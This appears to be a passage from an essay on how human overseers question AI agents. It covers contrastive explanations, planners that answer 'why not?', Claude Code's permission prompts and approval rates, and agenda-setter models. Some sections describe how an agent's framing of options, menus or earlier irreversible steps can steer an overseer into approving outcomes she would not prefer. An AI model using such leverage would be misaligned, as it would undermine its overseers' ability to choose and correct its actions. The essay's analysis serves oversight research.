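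In the database case, the agent's second choice might be Wednesday night, while most engineers would have picked Sunday. Explaining why tonight is better than Wednesday would be accurate but of little use to them. Buçinca and colleagues therefore predict the foil with a separate model trained on choices people made without AI.

### Pilates for Natalie

One of the adviser's tasks concerns Natalie, a fictional 62-year-old retiree who isn't very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes exercising indoors and in a group. The user has to pick the best exercise for her from aerobics, bicycling, boxing, jogging mixed with walking, pilates, resistance training and swimming. The adviser suggests pilates.

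To find a foil, the adviser scores every exercise *y* for the person *x*. It starts from a list of seven numbers, g(*x*, *y*), that describe how well the two fit. Two of them concern intensity (too hard or too easy), three concern goals (cardiovascular fitness, muscle and flexibility) and two concern preferences (indoors or outdoors, alone or in a group). The score is a weighted sum of these numbers. One set of weights, *w*ₑ, comes from the rankings of an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement. The other, *w*ₕ, comes from the choices of laypeople. The foil is the exercise that scores highest with the laypeople's weights, leaving out the adviser's own suggestion:

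foil = the *y* ≠ fact with the highest *w*ₕ · g(*x*, *y*)

For Natalie, this is resistance training. The adviser then switches to the expert's weights to select its reasons:

Δ = *w*ₑ ∘ g(*x*, fact) − *w*ₑ ∘ g(*x*, foil)

The symbol ∘ means that each number is multiplied by its own weight and the results are not added up, so Δ is also a list. A positive entry means the suggestion is better than the foil in that respect, a negative entry means the foil is better, and zeros are left out.

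GPT-4 turned the list into prose. Natalie's explanation is that resistance training may build muscle better, but pilates does more for her flexibility. It doesn't mention intensity or her preferences. The one-sided version covers intensity, goals and preferences: pilates is gentle enough for her, serves both her goals, and usually takes place in a group and often indoors.

GPT-4 had instructions to mention the foil's advantages, which Lipton's Difference Condition doesn't require. But the instructions covered only the foil shown, so a user would learn of any advantage swimming had over pilates for Natalie only if swimming were the foil.

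### The five groups

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 adults in the United States online and analysed the answers of 628, after removing people who seemed inattentive or distracted. Everyone did 5 tasks alone, then 14 with whatever support their group received, then 5 more alone. The groups were:

- **No AI.** These people worked alone throughout.
- **One-sided explanation.** The adviser suggested an exercise and gave the reasons for it.
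- **Predicted foil.** The screen named an exercise that "many people" would choose, then explained why the adviser's suggestion was better.
- **Random foil.** The screen looked the same, but the computer drew the foil at random from the other six exercises.
- **User's own answer.** People chose an exercise first. The adviser then explained why its suggestion was better than their choice, or gave a one-sided explanation if they had already agreed with it.

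The adviser was a simulation, which let the researchers control its mistakes. It was right on 10 of the 14 tasks. People working alone are right about 30% of the time.

No group saw the adviser's own second choice as the foil, so the experiment can't show that predicting people's answers works better than the older rule of using that second choice. In a separate check, the predicted foil also matched the expert model's second choice about 63% of the time.

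The predictions were fairly crude as well. Buçinca and colleagues trained the human model on only 100 choices by 20 people. In 69% of cases, it correctly predicted which of two exercises someone would prefer, compared with 50% for guessing. It was also better at the task than the people it modelled. On 50 new characters, its top choice matched the expert model's 60% of the time. Whenever they matched, the adviser had to use the human model's second choice as the foil, so the "likely human answer" was often a runner-up too.

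### What people learned

The first results column below shows the share of the final five tasks that people got right, adjusted for their performance on the first five. The second shows overreliance, measured as how often people followed the adviser when it was wrong.

| Group | Right afterwards, working alone | Followed a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted foil | .47 | .58 |
| User's own answer as foil | .43 | .59 |
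| Random foil | .41 | .54 |
| One-sided explanation | .39 | .58 |
| No AI | .32 | n/a |

The next table compares the groups' learning. The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and people often call .2 small and .5 medium.

| Comparison | *d* | 95% interval | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted foil over no AI | .65 | .37 to .94 | Yes |
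| Own answer over no AI | .47 | .19 to .74 | Yes |
| Random foil over no AI | .40 | .13 to .67 | Yes |
| One-sided over no AI | .30 | .03 to .57 | No |
| Predicted foil over one-sided | .35 | .11 to .60 | Yes |
| Own answer over one-sided | .16 | −.08 to .40 | No |
| Predicted foil over random | .26 | .02 to .50 | No (*p* = .09) |
| Predicted foil over own answer | .18 | −.07 to .43 | No |

(Two of the intervals exclude zero although the result isn't significant. The significance tests include a correction for making many comparisons, and the intervals don't.)

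The main finding is that people learned more from explanations with a predicted foil than from one-sided ones, though the gain was modest, at about 0.4 of a question out of five. Some of the gain may come from the line about what many people would choose, because users learn about a common mistake from it before they read any reasons. The random-foil group also saw this line, but their version was often false.

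The last row matters most for deciding who should choose the foil, and it is inconclusive. The interval runs from a slight advantage for the user's own answer to a moderate advantage for the prediction. Buçinca and colleagues write that the two are equally effective on objective measures, but their study is too small to establish that.

It's still surprising that the user's own answer didn't work better as a foil, since it can't be misidentified. One likely reason is that people in this group saw a contrast only when they disagreed with the adviser. Another may be that someone who is right 30% of the time is often guessing, and being told why a guess is wrong teaches less than being told why a popular answer is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues expect that models fitted to each person would produce better foils and more learning. They may be right, but no model could fit a person better than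 her own answer does, and here that answer did no better than a prediction of the average person's answer.

Predicted foils also helped people more if they scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking. Among people who saw predicted foils, high scorers got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for low scorers (*d* = .47, interval .11 to .84). An overseer who rarely considers alternatives may therefore gain less from being shown one.

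### When the adviser was wrong

Learning matters for oversight in the long run, because an overseer who understands the task is more likely to notice mistakes. A more direct test is whether people reject bad suggestions, and no choice of foil helped them do that. Overreliance was between .54 and .59 in every group with an adviser, with no significant differences. On the tasks where the adviser was wrong, people who had it got 14% right, compared with 29% for people without it.

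People with the adviser were right 56% of the time, but would have scored 71% by accepting every suggestion. Together, these figures imply that they followed roughly 73% of the right suggestions and a little under 60% of the wrong ones, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the foils were partly to blame. To make the adviser err, they had it suggest the wrong answer that the human model ranked highest. The predicted foil was the next-ranked wrong answer, so people were comparing two wrong answers. The researchers add that the foil was the worse of the two, but their rule guarantees only that laypeople were less likely to choose it.

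In some earlier studies, people relied less on wrong advice when they got a second opinion, and Buçinca and colleagues think the bad foils may have prevented that benefit here. The problem is smaller when there are only two possible answers. In a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues, a language model helped people check factual claims, and people relied less on its wrong verdicts when they saw evidence both for and against each claim. A claim is either true or false, so whenever the model's verdict is wrong, the foil is right. With seven exercises, or with all the ways of dealing with a full disk, the advice and the foil can both be wrong.

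This can't be the whole explanation, though, because it doesn't fit the group who answered first. Their foil was their own answer, which must sometimes have been right, so the adviser sometimes argued against a correct choice. Overreliance in this group was still .59. Earlier studies had found that people follow wrong advice less often if they commit to an answer before seeing a one-sided explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an explanation aimed at the person's own answer is more persuasive, which may have cancelled out that benefit. If they are right, an overseer who names her foil also tells the agent which objection it has to overcome.

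The wrong suggestions were also hard to catch because the researchers had the adviser support them with true facts about exercise. A user who checked these reasons would find them true, as with the robot's "because I have a spatula".

The authors report one more effect of foils in an appendix. People who rejected the adviser's suggestion picked the foil more often if they had been shown it than if they had seen only a one-sided explanation, which mentions no foil. This happened about as often with random foils as with predicted ones. Whoever chooses the foil therefore influences what people fall back on when they distrust the system. An overseer who turns down tonight's migration might settle on Sunday simply because the agent mentioned it.

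Participants could see the full menu of seven exercises throughout, so someone who doubted both pilates and resistance training could look through the other five. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about alternatives that people haven't thought of. An overseer who has never considered the log files has no such menu to remind her of them.

### Having to answer first

People who had to answer first, and so supply the foil themselves, felt less competent and less connected to the AI than people in the other three groups with an adviser. They also felt less autonomous than the predicted-foil and random-foil groups, and about as autonomous as the group given one-sided explanations. The groups didn't differ significantly in how demanding or enjoyable they found the task.

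These feelings were a poor guide to how well people did. How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned. Feeling connected to the AI, which the questionnaire measured partly by asking about trust, correlated with higher accuracy (.26) but also with more overreliance (.22). Winikoff's trust ratings couldn't distinguish between the two.

The design also changed two things at once. People in this group supplied the foil, but they also had to commit to an answer on every task and then read why the adviser's was better. The paper compares this to working under a micromanager. An overseer who types "Why not Sunday?" may well feel differently, because she has chosen to ask about one decision that puzzles her and needn't believe that Sunday is the right answer.

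A system can also take the foil from official guidelines, where they exist, rather than from the user or a prediction. Buçinca and colleagues suggest this, and cite research in which clinicians wanted AI advice compared with the existing standard of care. For the database, the company's maintenance handbook could supply the foil. Nobody would have to answer first, and the agent could not pick a weak alternative, though whoever wrote the handbook might not have thought of the log files either.

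### Other experiments

The learning result needs replication, and the closest attempt so far is inconclusive. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) gave each of 85 students and recent graduates one of four chatbots to help them understand a concept and solve a coin-weighing puzzle. One chatbot used Buçinca and colleagues' idea, with a language model that guessed a foil, such as a common misconception, and challenged the participant with it. Participants who used this chatbot understood more than those with an ordinary one, by *d* = .32 on the concept and .74 on the puzzle, but neither difference was significant after correction.

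With only about 21 people per group, that isn't evidence that the foils failed. The effect of .74 is twice what Buçinca and colleagues found when they compared predicted foils with one-sided explanations. But a chatbot that gave hints instead of solutions had a larger effect on the puzzle (*d* = 1.14), which was significant. The comparison is confounded, because all three experimental chatbots also gave shorter answers and offered summaries and quizzes. A more practical problem is that users can skip even a well-chosen foil. In the usage logs, the contrastive chatbot presented about 2.5 of its challenges per task, and students answered about 0.8.

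Studies of which explanations people prefer also have mixed results. Winikoff's participants preferred contrastive explanations in some scenarios and full ones in others. In Robeer (2018), *Contrastive Explanation for Machine Learning*, 121 people compared contrastive explanations from foil trees with non-contrastive ones. They found the contrastive explanations easier to understand and were more willing to act on a decision explained that way.

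People may also want different kinds of comparison. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) sets out six kinds of explanation for a refused loan, including comparisons with another person, with the applicant's own past, and with a hypothetical outcome. An applicant might want the first if she suspects unfair treatment, the second if she wonders what has changed since her last application, or the third if she wants to know what to do next. A model that predicts only which outcome she expected would not identify which comparison she wants.

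## A planner that answers "why not?" questions

In the exercise experiment, people who supplied their own foil got an argument against it, even when their answer was right. A planner is a program that takes a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and searches for a sequence that reaches the goal. It can instead work out what would happen if it followed the user's alternative, and show her both plans. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest method for questioning a planner.

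### What people ask about a plan

The researchers first studied what people want to ask about plans. Fifteen people with no background in planning watched three animated plans, in which a family crosses a river, trucks and planes deliver packages, and a robot arranges objects on a grid. They wrote down every question they had. For the first video they could ask anything, but for the other two they had to ask about decisions or actions in the plan. They wrote 168 questions, about 11 each, and 157 of these were "why" questions.

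| Question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan? | 75 |
| Why this action at this point rather than that one? | 35 |
| Why is this action missing from the plan? | 17 |
| Why this order rather than the reverse? | 10 |
| Questions about when an action happens (three types) | 14 |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 |

Krarup and colleagues count the first five rows as contrastive, which makes 151 questions, or 90%. Their definition is generous: it includes "Why did the robot go there?" because the question can mean "rather than not going there". Participants named another action they had expected in only the 35 questions in the second row, about a fifth of the total. For example, one participant asked why the son swapped places with the fisherman, and added that the fisherman should pick up the daughter. So the study is good evidence that people ask "why" about plans,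 but weaker evidence that they usually have a particular alternative in mind.

### One delivery, step by step

The paper's main example is a warehouse with six shelves in a ring and two robots, Tom and Jerry. One pallet has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot must prepare a shelf before either robot can put a pallet on it, and can't do so while carrying a pallet. The robots can't be at the same shelf at the same time.

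In the plan, Tom goes ahead to prepare shelves 6 and 1, then moves to shelf 2. Jerry carries the first pallet to shelf 6, picks up the second one there and takes it to shelf 1. The plan takes 20 minutes.

Tom reaches shelf 6 after three minutes, so a user might wonder why he doesn't pick up the second pallet himself. The software handles her question in five steps:

1. She chooses "Why is this action not used?" from a menu and fills in Tom, the second pallet and shelf 6.
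2. The software turns the question into a constraint. Here it adds a condition to the goal, that Tom must at some point have loaded that pallet at shelf 6.
3. The same planner solves the constrained problem.
4. A separate program checks that the new plan also works in the original, unconstrained problem.
5. The screen shows the two plans side by side, with their costs and with colours for actions that are new, missing or at a different time.

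Krarup and colleagues write the new problem as Π × φ, where Π is the original problem and φ is the constraint. Every plan for Π × φ is a plan for Π that also satisfies φ.

The new plan takes 23.5 minutes. Tom can't prepare shelf 1 while carrying a pallet, so he prepares it first and then goes back to shelf 6 for the second pallet. Meanwhile, Jerry waits at shelf 5 with the first pallet for about 11 minutes because Tom is in the way. The user has to work out these reasons from the two plans, and several participants in a later study wanted the software to explain them.

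### When the user's plan is worse, impossible or better

In this example the user's idea is worse, and she learns how much worse. The answer changes if she words her question slightly differently and asks why Tom prepares shelf 6 *rather than* loading the pallet. The software now keeps the original plan up to that point, then has Tom load the pallet instead of preparing the shelf. Both robots end up holding pallets with no shelf ready, and neither can prepare one, so they are stuck.

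The planner finds no plan, and the user sees only a failure message. She could easily conclude that Tom can't deliver the second pallet, although he can if he prepares the shelves first. An overseer who asks "Why not Sunday?" could be misled in the same way if the agent tries to move tonight's plan to Sunday without changing anything else.

The third possibility is that the user's plan is better. To see how often the planner could answer, Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about 12 standard planning problems. The planner failed to find a plan in time for 86 of the questions. On the harder problems, many questions led to better plans than the original. In the best case, replacing one action cut a crate-stacking plan from about 256 units of time to 171. No question improved the plans for the easier problems, perhaps because those plans were already as good as possible.

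A constraint can improve a plan because real planners have limited time, and the constraint can steer the search away from an unpromising area. A planner that always found the best plan would never do better with a constraint, since it could have chosen any plan for Π × φ from the start.

If the planner finds a better plan under the constraint, that proves the original wasn't the best. The user can therefore check the agent with her question as well as learn from it. She doesn't have to trust the agent's account of its reasons, because she has a second plan she can inspect and use. Krarup and colleagues think the system should then acknowledge that her plan appears better and explain why.

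"Better" here means better by the planner's own measure, which in these problems was total time. An agent that measures only downtime would not count it as an advantage of a Sunday migration that two engineers are on duty that day. If it did count this, neither night might be clearly better. Krarup and colleagues suggest that the system should then show how the differences between the plans affect each objective.

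### Foils that name only part of a plan

The user in the warehouse named one action, and the planner filled in the rest of the alternative plan. Her suggestion was a partial foil, which sets a condition on the alternative but leaves everything else open.

She can question a step in the plan without suggesting a replacement. Tom's last move, from shelf 1 to shelf 2, looks pointless because he has already prepared both shelves. If she asks why it's there, the software forbids the move and produces a new plan, which again takes 23.5 minutes. Tom turns out to be moving so that Jerry can reach shelf 1.

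This partly answers the worry about overseers who can't think of the serious alternatives. Suppose the overseer of the database has never thought of the old log files, but asks why the agent wants to migrate at all. To answer her, a planner would have to look for a way to reach its goal without the migration. If the goal is to keep enough disk space free, and deleting files is among its possible actions, it may suggest deleting the logs. If the goal is to get the database onto the new machine, it will only report that no plan exists. So she can sometimes discover an option by questioning a step, but this depends on how someone wrote the goal and the list of actions.

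The drawback of a partial foil is that the planner chooses which version of it the user sees. In another warehouse example, the user asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4. The planner sends him on a detour to prepare it, but nobody uses the shelf, and the plan takes three minutes longer. Krarup and colleagues then tried a stricter constraint, requiring the action to contribute to the goal. The planner had Tom put the first pallet down on shelf 4 and pick it up again, in a plan that took 29 minutes. Neither plan is a fair test of whatever alternative she had in mind.

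She can respond by adding another constraint, such as forbidding the detour. In a further test, Krarup and colleagues applied up to 12 random questions cumulatively to each of 30 problems, with five minutes of planning time per question. In 20 of the problems, the planner still had a plan after all 12 questions.

They also tested the system with 20 volunteers, who asked their own questions about the warehouse plan. Half of them saw the costs and the highlighted differences, and the other half saw only the two plans. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 in the first group and 3 in the second. But both groups chose their own foils, so the study can't show whether choosing them helped. The original plan was also the best possible one, so there was no mistake for the volunteers to find.

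### When a question reveals a preference

A user may ask "Why not X?" because she wants X. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2022) presents a planning assistant that treats a foil as evidence of the user's unstated preferences. In the paper's example, a fire chief plans the response to a small fire in Tempe, Arizona. She sees the suggested plan and enters a partial foil with four actions: send small engines, send big engines, post on social media and address the press. No plan can contain all four, because sending the small engines rules out the big ones, and posting on social media rules out a separate address to the press.

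RADAR-X first explains why the foil fails. It compares its own model of the situation with a model of the chief's beliefs, which must be supplied in advance, and looks for the smallest correction to her beliefs that would rule out the foil. The rule about the press is enough, so the explanation leaves out the rule about the engines. She could still believe afterward that she can send both kinds of engine.

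The system can then revise the plan in three ways:

- It finds the plan that keeps as much of her foil as possible.
- It shows her which actions conflict, and she decides what to drop.
- It shows her the largest combinations that would work, and she picks one.

The first method kept the small engines and the press address, the two actions in her foil that were already in the original plan. It left out the two she had tried to add, though Valmeekam and colleagues recognise that she may care more about those. The other two methods let her choose, but they took about 30 seconds of computing in this example, and the time can grow very quickly with longer foils.

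Treating questions as preferences is riskier in oversight. An overseer may ask "Why not Sunday?" to test the plan, even if she doesn't want to migrate on Sunday. An agent that treats every question as a preference could abandon a good plan just because she asked about it.

Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether people pose their own foils. Each of 35 students chose a delivery plan, and the system then suggested a different one, which looked invalid because the researchers had withheld some information from the students. Of the 32 who asked for an explanation, only 12 asked why the system hadn't chosen their plan. The other 20 asked why it had chosen its plan over all others, although they too had just chosen a plan of their own.

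Students who asked about their own plan got one missing fact, and a second if they asked for more. After the second, 83% accepted the suggestion, compared with 42% of those who got both facts at once. This may be because smaller pieces are easier to follow, but the students chose which question to ask, so the two groups may have already differed. The suggestion was also always right, so the higher acceptance rate could reflect either better understanding or a greater willingness to say yes.

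### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that letting people ask "why not?" isn't enough. In his view, contrastive explanations are "persuasive", because they give only the evidence for the machine's recommendation and against the alternatives. He proposes "evaluative AI", in which the person names a hypothesis and the machine gives evidence for and against it, without necessarily recommending anything.

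Miller compares two friends. Bluster always gives an opinion on the right answer, even when unsure, and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and tells you the evidence for and against it. In his medical example, a doctor examines a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses. The tool narrows these to three likely ones, and the doctor asks about one of them, basal cell carcinoma. The lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, but its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin lesions.

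An overseer who asked about Sunday would hear about the two engineers as well as the billing job. She could then ask about tonight and get the same kind of answer. Miller's criticism applies less to Krarup and colleagues' planner, which can show that the user's plan is better. But Miller's proposal also covers comparisons between two options the machine never recommended, such as Sunday and Wednesday.

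He doesn't think people should simply keep an open mind. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one idea did poorly, and those who stayed open to everything did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested part of the proposal on 302 people, who judged whether the price of a house was low, medium or high. The AI model's prediction was right for 6 of the 12 houses. For each feature *x* of a house and each hypothesis *h*, the system calculated the weight of evidence:

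woe(*h* | *x*) = log [ P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) ]

The result is positive if the feature is more common among houses for which *h* is true than among the others, and negative if it is less common. For example, a good location might count for "high" and against "low".

The table shows how often people's answers agreed with the model's prediction, which only the first group saw.

| What people saw | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
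|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence about it | 82% | 74% |
| The evidence about the prediction, but not the prediction itself | 59% | 54% |
| The evidence about all three prices, but no prediction | 76% | 53% |

People who saw evidence about all three prices but no recommendation agreed with the model 22 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The gap was 8 points for people who saw a recommendation. These results are better evidence for oversight than Winikoff's trust ratings because they measure agreement with right and wrong outputs separately. However, the group without a recommendation rejected slightly more correct predictions.

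The experiment didn't test Miller's central idea that people should name the hypotheses. The three price bands were on the screen from the start, so nobody had to think of a hypothesis. The result supports showing evidence for every option, which is easy with three price bands but much harder with all the ways of dealing with a full disk.

Evidence can also mislead. In a follow-up with 95 people, all the evidence about one house favoured "medium" and counted strongly against "high", which was the right answer. Everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose "medium".

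### Objections to leaving the question to the overseer

The case for having the overseer pose the foil is that the agent doesn't have to guess which alternative she means or model what she knows. It also can't pick a weak comparison to make its plan look good, and her question can uncover a better plan. There are three main objections.

One limitation is that the overseer has to ask her questions in the planner's terms. Krarup and colleagues assume that the user and the planner share the same names for actions and objects. Their menus help, because the user can pick from the actions that exist. But if the model has no "delete files" action, an overseer can't ask about deleting the log files, even if she thinks of it. She also can't directly ask why a delivery took so long, because the planner's vocabulary has no term for the time between two actions. Krarup and colleagues reply that she can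 get closer to such a question by asking several simpler ones, though she has to work out which.

Another objection is that asking questions takes effort. The warehouse plan had only 13 actions, but volunteers with the full interface spent an average of 24 minutes on it and asked roughly five questions. An overseer who approves dozens of actions a day couldn't do this for each one. Miller concedes that evaluative AI is unlikely to reduce mental effort, and recommends it for medium- and high-stakes decisions that don't come up often. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that people may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. The participants in Le and colleagues' experiment took no longer when they saw evidence for every option, but they didn't have to think of questions.

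The most serious objection is that the planner being questioned also produces the answer. It may find only a poor version of the foil, or none, when a good one exists. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) addresses part of this problem with a method for proving, within set limits, that no plan exists, so that users don't mistake a failed search for an impossible request.

Both plans also rely on the same model of the world. If the agent wrongly believes that the billing job runs on Sunday, Sunday will look bad however carefully the agent plans the alternative. Krarup and colleagues also acknowledge in an early version of their paper that this kind of explanation can't directly answer questions about how the planner arrived at its plan. An overseer can learn that Sunday would be worse, which may be enough to approve the plan, without learning that the agent picked the right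 night for a bad reason, such as an outdated instruction.

This objection is weaker if the overseer's alternative comes out better and passes a separate check, because she then has a usable plan and it matters little that the original planner found it. If the alternative comes out worse, she has more reason for doubt, because a weak search would produce the same result. She can then put the question to a different planner. Krarup and colleagues' system works with any planner that uses the same modelling language, and Sarwar helped to build a tool that lets users compare explanations from two planners.

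If the agent is built on a language model, the overseer can ask about the log files in her own words, so the vocabulary problem mostly disappears. But such an agent can also answer "Why not Sunday?" with a plausible sentence about the billing job without working out a Sunday migration, and there may be no formal model to check its answer against. To keep the main benefit of Krarup and colleagues' method, a developer could require the agent to write out the Sunday plan in full and try it on a copy of the database. The overseer could then compare the results with those of tonight's plan.

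## A coding agent that asks for permission or offers a menu

Working out a second plan in full makes sense for a database migration, but a programmer using a coding agent may face dozens of decisions a day. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is a widely used agent that edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. When it needs a decision from the user, who is its overseer, it sends a short request. It either asks permission for a single action, where the alternative is not taking that action, or offers a menu of options it has written.

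### Permission prompts and menus

Anthropic's developer documentation describes both permission prompts and menus. Before an action such as deleting files, Claude Code shows the user the action and waits for permission. In the documentation's simplest example, the user types "y" to allow it and any other reply counts as a refusal, so the default is no action.

Claude Code asks a clarifying question when a task has several valid approaches. A user who wants help with a mobile app, for example, may have to choose between one app for all phones and a separate app for each operating system. The agent writes two to four options for each question and can ask up to four questions at once. Anthropic warns that these options "won't always cover what users want", and advises developers who build on Claude Code to add an "Other" choice with a text box. Claude Code's own question screen has one.

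If Claude Code managed the company's database, a permission prompt would show the overseer the migration command and let her approve or reject it. A menu might offer migrating tonight, migrating on Sunday or buying a bigger disk, which would help if she hadn't thought of Sunday. But all three options are based on the assumption that the company needs more space, and the menu includes doing nothing only if the agent lists it. She could type "delete the old log files" in the "Other" box, but she would have to think of it herself.

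Developers can also let users answer a permission prompt with more than yes or no. The user can:

- change the action before approving it, for example by limiting a command to one folder
- approve it and have Claude Code remember the answer, so that matching actions go ahead without a prompt
- refuse and give a reason, which the agent sees and may act on
- refuse and suggest an alternative
- drop the request and give the agent a completely new instruction.

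Several of these replies let the overseer propose her own alternative, but as an instruction rather than a question. If she replies "Do it on Sunday", the agent may reschedule the migration without mentioning the billing job. If she wants to know why it didn't choose Sunday, she can write that as her reason for refusing, but then she has to block the action to ask.

An overseer who chooses to have an approval remembered also settles the comparison for future actions. Claude Code offers this option only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow, so she can see what she is agreeing to, but not the circumstances in which the agent will later use that permission.

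When Claude Code stops work, it is often to offer the user a choice. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified why the agent stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns, where a turn is one stretch of work between user messages. The agent stopped to present a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to get approval or confirmation in 11%. These figures probably leave out most permission prompts, which pause a turn without ending it, so they don't show whether users are more often offered a choice or asked for permission.

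### How often people approve

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected a much larger share, 39%, of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval before starting larger pieces of work.

The high approval rates don't establish that people approve because the prompt gives them nothing better to compare the action with, since several other explanations fit the rates equally well.

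One possible reason for a high approval rate is that most of the actions are fine, but the rate doesn't show how well the overseer spots the ones that aren't. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 970 are sound. An overseer who refuses exactly the 30 unsound ones approves 97%. An overseer who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but she will catch only about one of the unsound requests.

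Another explanation is habit. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

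The foil was the same throughout, so it can't explain the decline. It was also the right foil, because not running a dangerous command is better than running it, but most testers approved the command anyway. They may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Nobody in the study saw a different foil, so a better comparison might still have helped.

The gap between plans and single actions doesn't isolate the effect of the foil either. A plan has many steps, so the user has more to object to. The available replies also differ, because according to Anthropic's documentation, someone who doesn't want to approve a plan can choose "No, keep planning" and tell the agent what to change. Many of the 39% may have liked most of the plan and wanted one correction. Perhaps people push back more when a refusal leads to a better version, but Anthropic's figures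 can't separate that effect from the other differences.

The 97% also comes from a selected group of prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Users with broad rules no longer see most prompts, and the rise from 93% to 97% could reflect changes in who still sees prompts, which prompts they see, or how good the agent's proposals are. Anthropic published both figures while arguing for replacing most prompts with automatic checks, so it had a reason to emphasise how little the prompts achieve.

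Researchers could test whether the foil matters by showing two groups the same mixture of sound and unsound actions. One group would see a plain yes-or-no prompt, and the other would see a prompt that also names a serious alternative. The researchers would then compare how many sound and unsound actions each group approved.

### When doing nothing is the worst option

Even an overseer who reads every prompt carefully can approve actions she doesn't much like. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, explain why with a model of local votes on public spending. An official, whom they call the agenda setter, proposes a budget, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback fixed by law applies, such as last year's budget or no money. The worse the fallback is for the voters, the larger the budget they will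 accept to avoid it.

The same reasoning works for one overseer and one agent. We can place the possible outcomes on a line and define each party's loss as the distance between the outcome and its ideal. The overseer's ideal is 0, the agent's is 3, and doing nothing gives 4. In the database case, 0 could stand for deleting the old logs, 2 for migrating on Sunday, 3 for migrating tonight and 4 for letting the disk fill up.

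The agent proposes 3. The overseer's loss is 3 if she approves and 4 if she refuses, so she approves, and the agent gets its preferred outcome. The table shows how the result changes with her other options.

| Her options besides the proposal of 3 | Her smallest loss if she turns down 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing, which gives 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Doing nothing (4), or naming 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Doing nothing (4), or naming 0 | 0 | 0 |
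| Doing nothing, which gives 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the disk might have room for another year. The overseer rejects the proposal of 3, and asking for less wouldn't help the agent. The overseer would now accept only outcomes between −1 and 1, and the agent prefers none of those to the 1 it gets if nothing happens.

The no-action default therefore protects the overseer much less when something has to be done than when she could live with doing nothing. In the first row she makes no mistake, since 3 is better than 4. She could approve 97% of an agent's requests for equally good reasons and still have preferred something else in many of those cases. The second and third rows show how much she gains from naming an alternative, if she can think of it and the agent can carry it out.

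Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. If a new bridge is worth building, the best size for it doesn't depend on the state of the old one. But the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get approved. In their three-voter example, if the old bridge is bad enough, the department can pass a plan so expensive that all three voters would prefer a cheaper one.

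Romer and Rosenthal also discuss "zero-base" budgeting, a proposal for the US Congress to review each programme from zero every few years. They suggest that the plan, which was meant to cut waste, could instead strengthen the agencies, because legislators would accept an inflated budget rather than let an important programme drop to nothing. Requiring an agent to get approval before it does anything could similarly strengthen the agent's position when the work has to be done. The company could weaken that position by setting a decent fallback in advance, such as deleting logs more than a year old whenever the disk is nearly full.

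The model doesn't require bad faith. Romer and Rosenthal assume that officials want the largest budget they can get, but add that a school superintendent may sincerely believe that the community needs more schooling. An agent might similarly favour thorough fixes over small ones without trying to mislead anyone. Describing an agent that deliberately hides options requires a different model.

Some of the model's other assumptions fit Claude Code poorly. Romer and Rosenthal consider a single vote, but a user who refuses one action will often get another proposal. If she expects the next one to be 2, she should refuse 3 even though doing nothing would give 4. This reduces the agent's advantage, but only if she suspects a better proposal exists.

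An agent's earlier steps can also change what happens if the overseer refuses, whereas the official in a local referendum doesn't control the fallback. Suppose the agent gets approval to shut down the database, then asks to copy it to the new machine. If the overseer refuses the second request and nothing else happens, the company has no working database. She might have rejected the whole plan at the start, but refusing is much worse at the second prompt than at the first.

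Romer and Rosenthal's official knows what the voters will accept. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020) study a proposer who doesn't know what the person with the veto will accept, and they show that offering a menu may then serve the proposer best. Suppose an agent wants to fix a bug by rewriting a whole module, while the overseer wants a smaller change, but the agent doesn't know how small. If it proposes the full rewrite, she may refuse and leave the bug in place. If it offers changes of several sizes, she can pick the one she likes best.

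When the risk of refusal is high enough, the proposer does best by offering every option between doing nothing and its own ideal. The other party then often gets exactly what she wants, so the proposer gains little from being the one who writes the proposal.

The menu doesn't help the overseer of the database, though. Doing nothing gives 4 and the agent's ideal is 3, so the menu would contain only outcomes from 3 to 4, and she would still choose 3. A menu helps only overseers who want less change than the agent does, because the agent gains nothing by offering outcomes beyond its own ideal.

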